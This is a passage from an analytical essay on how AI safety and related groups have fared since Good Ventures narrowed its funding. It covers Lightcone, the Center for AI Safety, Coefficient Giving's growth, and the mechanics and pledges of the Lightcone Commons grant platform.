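SFF is also short of time. Over 200 applications remained in the 2026 round after an initial filter, and SFF expected each recommender to spend about 30 hours on the whole process. That allows about nine minutes per application, and less after meetings. Some recommenders put in far more than 30 hours, but a group that Coefficient's staff had no time to investigate could easily get only a very quick look from SFF too.

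### Lightcone and the rationality groups

Lightcone was the most visible organization to lose funding in the 2024 exits. Open Philanthropy's last grants had given it about $1.5 million a year, and by December 2024 Todd was describing a major funding shortfall. He thought LessWrong had been a cost-effective way to build a movement. He was less sure about Lightcone's event space, because its value depends more on one's view of the Bay Area rationality community.

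Lightcone told potential donors that many of the institutions that used to fund it had stopped or cut back for political or institutional reasons, not because they doubted its cost-effectiveness, and that it now relied on private individuals. One of its appeals, Manifund's *lightcone infrastructure*, shows $82,005 raised toward a goal of $1 million. Lightcone also raises money in other ways, so this isn't its total support, but it gives some idea of how many small gifts it takes to replace one institution.

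In 2026 Lightcone still runs LessWrong and the Lighthaven venue, and it has started a funding platform. MIRI, from the same list of rationality groups, did much better when Moskovitz gave it $10 million. Both are famous within the field and have loyal supporters, so they are probably closer to project A in the table than to D or E. A summer program with few alumni rich enough to donate would have had a harder time.

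### Digital minds and high school outreach

The funding gap for work on digital minds has narrowed. In late 2024, an employee of Rethink Priorities wrote that the organization had found some replacement money for its work on digital sentience but no long-term commitments. Longview has since set up a fund for digital minds, and Good Ventures is now open to funding such work.

It's harder to say how much money this adds up to. Macroscopic Ventures also funds work on the welfare of AI systems, but its roughly $30 million in 2025 had to cover other subjects too. Longview's project grants and fellowships pay for research but don't give an institute the security to hire people for five years. The employee is right to worry about long-term commitments, because a new academic field needs people willing to stake a career on it.

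The animal groups that lost funding at the same time had a similar experience. The Navigation Fund, whose money comes from Jed McCaleb, promised to sustain Rethink Priorities' work on insects through 2026, but other projects on invertebrates and wild animals still had no secure funding at the time. Temporary support of this kind works only if another donor takes over when it ends.

High school outreach needed the least money. Todd estimated that one outreach group, Non-trivial, had a funding gap of $1 million. That would have been about 5% of SFF's 2024 round, and one wealthy donor could have covered it. Good Ventures hasn't announced that it will fund this work again, so these groups presumably still need other donors.

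### The Center for AI Safety

Todd also mentioned the Center for AI Safety and its political Action Fund, both run by the researcher Dan Hendrycks. (The Center for AI Policy, which closed in 2025, was a separate group.) Todd credited Hendrycks's two organizations with some of the bigger successes in AI policy and wrote that they weren't receiving money from Open Philanthropy. SFF gave the center $1.1 million and the Action Fund $1.6 million, together about 14% of its 2024 round, but Todd thought they could have used more.

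He didn't say why Open Philanthropy wasn't funding the center. It wasn't in any of the categories he said Good Ventures had stopped funding, and he listed it alongside METR, which had chosen to avoid Open Philanthropy's money. Hendrycks also advises xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and some funders might see that role as a conflict of interest while others see it as useful access. Any of the causes in the earlier sections could apply, including a judgment that other groups were better.

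Hendrycks' two organizations together received $2.7 million from SFF, which shows that a group without Open Philanthropy's support could still raise a substantial amount. But seven organizations that each received that much would have used up the round's entire $19 million.

### A gap that Coefficient closed itself

Todd thought Open Philanthropy was underfunding technical safety research. The funder, now called Coefficient Giving, later raised its grants for this work from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025. The increase of $111 million is nearly six times what SFF gave to all causes in its 2024 round.

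That followed from a few hires and an open call for proposals, and no outside donor could have matched it. A shortage caused by a donor's unwillingness can last as long as the donor does, but one caused by a lack of staff can disappear within a year if the funder deals with it.

Coefficient spread the $157 million over more than 200 grants, averaging a little under $800,000 each. Manifund made much smaller grants in 2025, giving a total of about $6 million through 234 grants, or roughly $26,000 each. Todd suggested that smaller donors act as "angel donors" who back groups that need less than $250,000 and pass on the promising ones. BlueDot Impact, which trains people for careers in AI safety, is among the funders that have taken up this role. It began making fast grants in 2026 and planned about $4 million for the year. The Long-Term Future Fund, once an obvious place for an individual to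 apply, was going through a transition and warned of delays.

### How independent the new money is

Coefficient's partnerships team, which works with donors other than Good Ventures, grew from two people to ten. These donors gave at least $200 million through Coefficient in 2025, across all the causes it works on. That total doesn't show how much went to AI safety, let alone to groups that Good Ventures had excluded.

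Coefficient's total giving rose by more than 50% that year, while the money from other donors more than doubled. Other donors therefore probably gave around $100 million more than the year before, and Good Ventures around $250 million more. Other donors' share of the total grew, but the dollar gap between them and Good Ventures widened.

Berger also expects working with more donors to bring a "natural and somewhat appropriate" temptation toward caution. An adviser with 20 donors, rather than one couple, may prefer projects that none of the 20 would object to, in which case the extra donors do little to help a controversial group. This depends on whether staff match each project to the donor who wants it or look for projects that suit everyone.

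Longview more than doubled its giving in 2025, to at least $60 million, and it supports some work that Good Ventures turned down. But a group generally has to win over Longview's staff and then a donor. The Foundation for American Innovation found a better alternative by attracting money from conservative foundations and companies, but few AI safety groups have a second set of supporters like that.

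### Lightcone Commons

Good Ventures had refused to fund Habryka's organization. In 2026 he set up a platform to make donors less dependent on any one institution. He and his team had already helped build the software behind SFF's process. He told Chen, the founder of Manifund, that he finally acted because SFF had blocked all "speculation grants" to advocacy organizations that year. Chosen individuals can make these grants quickly, so that applicants don't have to wait for SFF's annual round. Habryka said that about 25 groups that had expected money had to wait, and he guessed that the delayed grants came to between $3 million and $10 million.

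These are Habryka's own rough figures, and he was about to launch a competitor. But if he's right about the decision, the fund that many excluded groups relied on had also created a gap.

Habryka's announcement, *Lightcone Commons* (2026), describes a simpler version of SFF's process:

1. An applicant answers four questions about the project, the people, the use of the money and the logistics. Evaluators can also recommend groups that never applied.
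2. Each evaluator ranks the projects they want to fund. They can ignore subjects they know nothing about.
3. Funders read the applications and most of the evaluations, then choose evaluators to follow or pick projects themselves.
4. If several funders want the same project, they split the cost in proportion to how much each is giving in the round.
5. Once every funder has approved the final list, each must pay within two months or lose the right to take part again.

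No funder can veto another's grant. The platform accepts individuals, companies, foreign groups and lobbying organizations, so a group's legal form doesn't disqualify it. Lightcone can still refuse to handle a grant through its nonprofit, but the donor could then pay the group directly. Lightcone's staff also read every application first and rate it from one to five stars. One reader asked whether these ratings would influence which groups get funded. They might, since busy evaluators will probably start with the highest-rated applications.

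### What Moskovitz agreed to

The announcement listed Moskovitz for about $5 million in the first round, and $10 million over the first year if that round went well. The list was tentative, and any funder could leave before the end. Moskovitz kept full control over where his share went. Tallinn planned to give $10 million if others gave at least as much.

Pledges from donors other than Moskovitz and Tallinn came to about $9.3 million, counting two anonymous donors at their listed minimums. If Moskovitz had withdrawn his $5 million and nobody had given more, the total would have fallen just short of Tallinn's condition.

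The cost-splitting rule can also help groups that Moskovitz would never fund himself. If he brings $5 million and Tallinn $10 million, and both want a project to receive $150,000, Moskovitz pays $50,000 and Tallinn $100,000. Without Moskovitz, Tallinn would have paid the full amount, so he has $50,000 left, which he could give to a project that Moskovitz dislikes.

Funders pay a 5% fee on top of their grants, with 2% going to evaluators and 3% to the platform. On $5 million, Lightcone's share would be $150,000, before any discount for large donors. Two years after Good Ventures ruled out grants to Lightcone, Moskovitz planned to pay it for a service, though he may not have changed his mind about LessWrong. If the platform handles $20 million every quarter, its fees could reach $2.4 million a year. That is more than Open Philanthropy used to give Lightcone, but running the platform also costs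 money.

In some ways the arrangement suits what Moskovitz said in 2024 that he wanted, because he can see what an evaluator would do with his money before committing any, and other donors share the decisions. But he is short of time, and Habryka suggests that a funder who doesn't already trust one of the evaluators set aside about 10 hours to choose among them, or 50 hours to pick projects directly. A funder who brings an evaluator along needs only two or three hours.

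By November the first round's grants had been decided, according to the Lightcone Commons website, roughly on the schedule Habryka had set. An Epistemics Fund sponsored by Ought, a nonprofit that works on better reasoning, had also begun taking applications through the platform, according to Lightcone Commons' *Apply via the Epistemics Fund*. Each application to the fund also enters the standard round, so it can reach two sets of donors.

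### Whether the gaps are still there

Todd expected that the most pressing gaps would probably be better covered "in a couple of years". Two years later, he seems right about technical safety and at least partly right about digital minds. He could be wrong about groups that lack funding mainly because a few particular donors don't want to support them.

If Good Ventures doubles its budget, the projects it won't consider still get nothing from it. The increase could even hurt them, because the groups it favors could offer higher salaries and hire away the excluded projects' staff. On the other hand, a donor who sees that Coefficient can easily pay for the popular projects has more reason to look for neglected ones, as Todd urged.

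The shortage of people to evaluate grants makes the outcome less predictable. A donor with no staff can follow Coefficient, which takes little effort but reproduces many of Coefficient's preferences, or can read applications in their own time. Commons tries to offer something in between, but it still draws on a fairly small circle. Its first evaluators included Habryka himself, Mowshowitz, and two leaders of MIRI, so a rationalist project should get a sympathetic reading there. An excluded project that rationalists also find unpromising may do no better than before.

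SFF could check whether the handicap has shrunk, because its recommenders already record how much they value the next dollar at every applicant. It could compare how much they valued the last dollar given to groups that Good Ventures won't fund with how much they valued the last dollar given to everyone else. If the two values were about equal in 2026, the gap that Todd saw has closed. If the first was still twice the second, the new money has mostly gone to groups that Good Ventures hadn't ruled out. SFF could publish the ratio without naming any group, and it would be useful to have before Anthropic's employees start to sell their shares in 2027.
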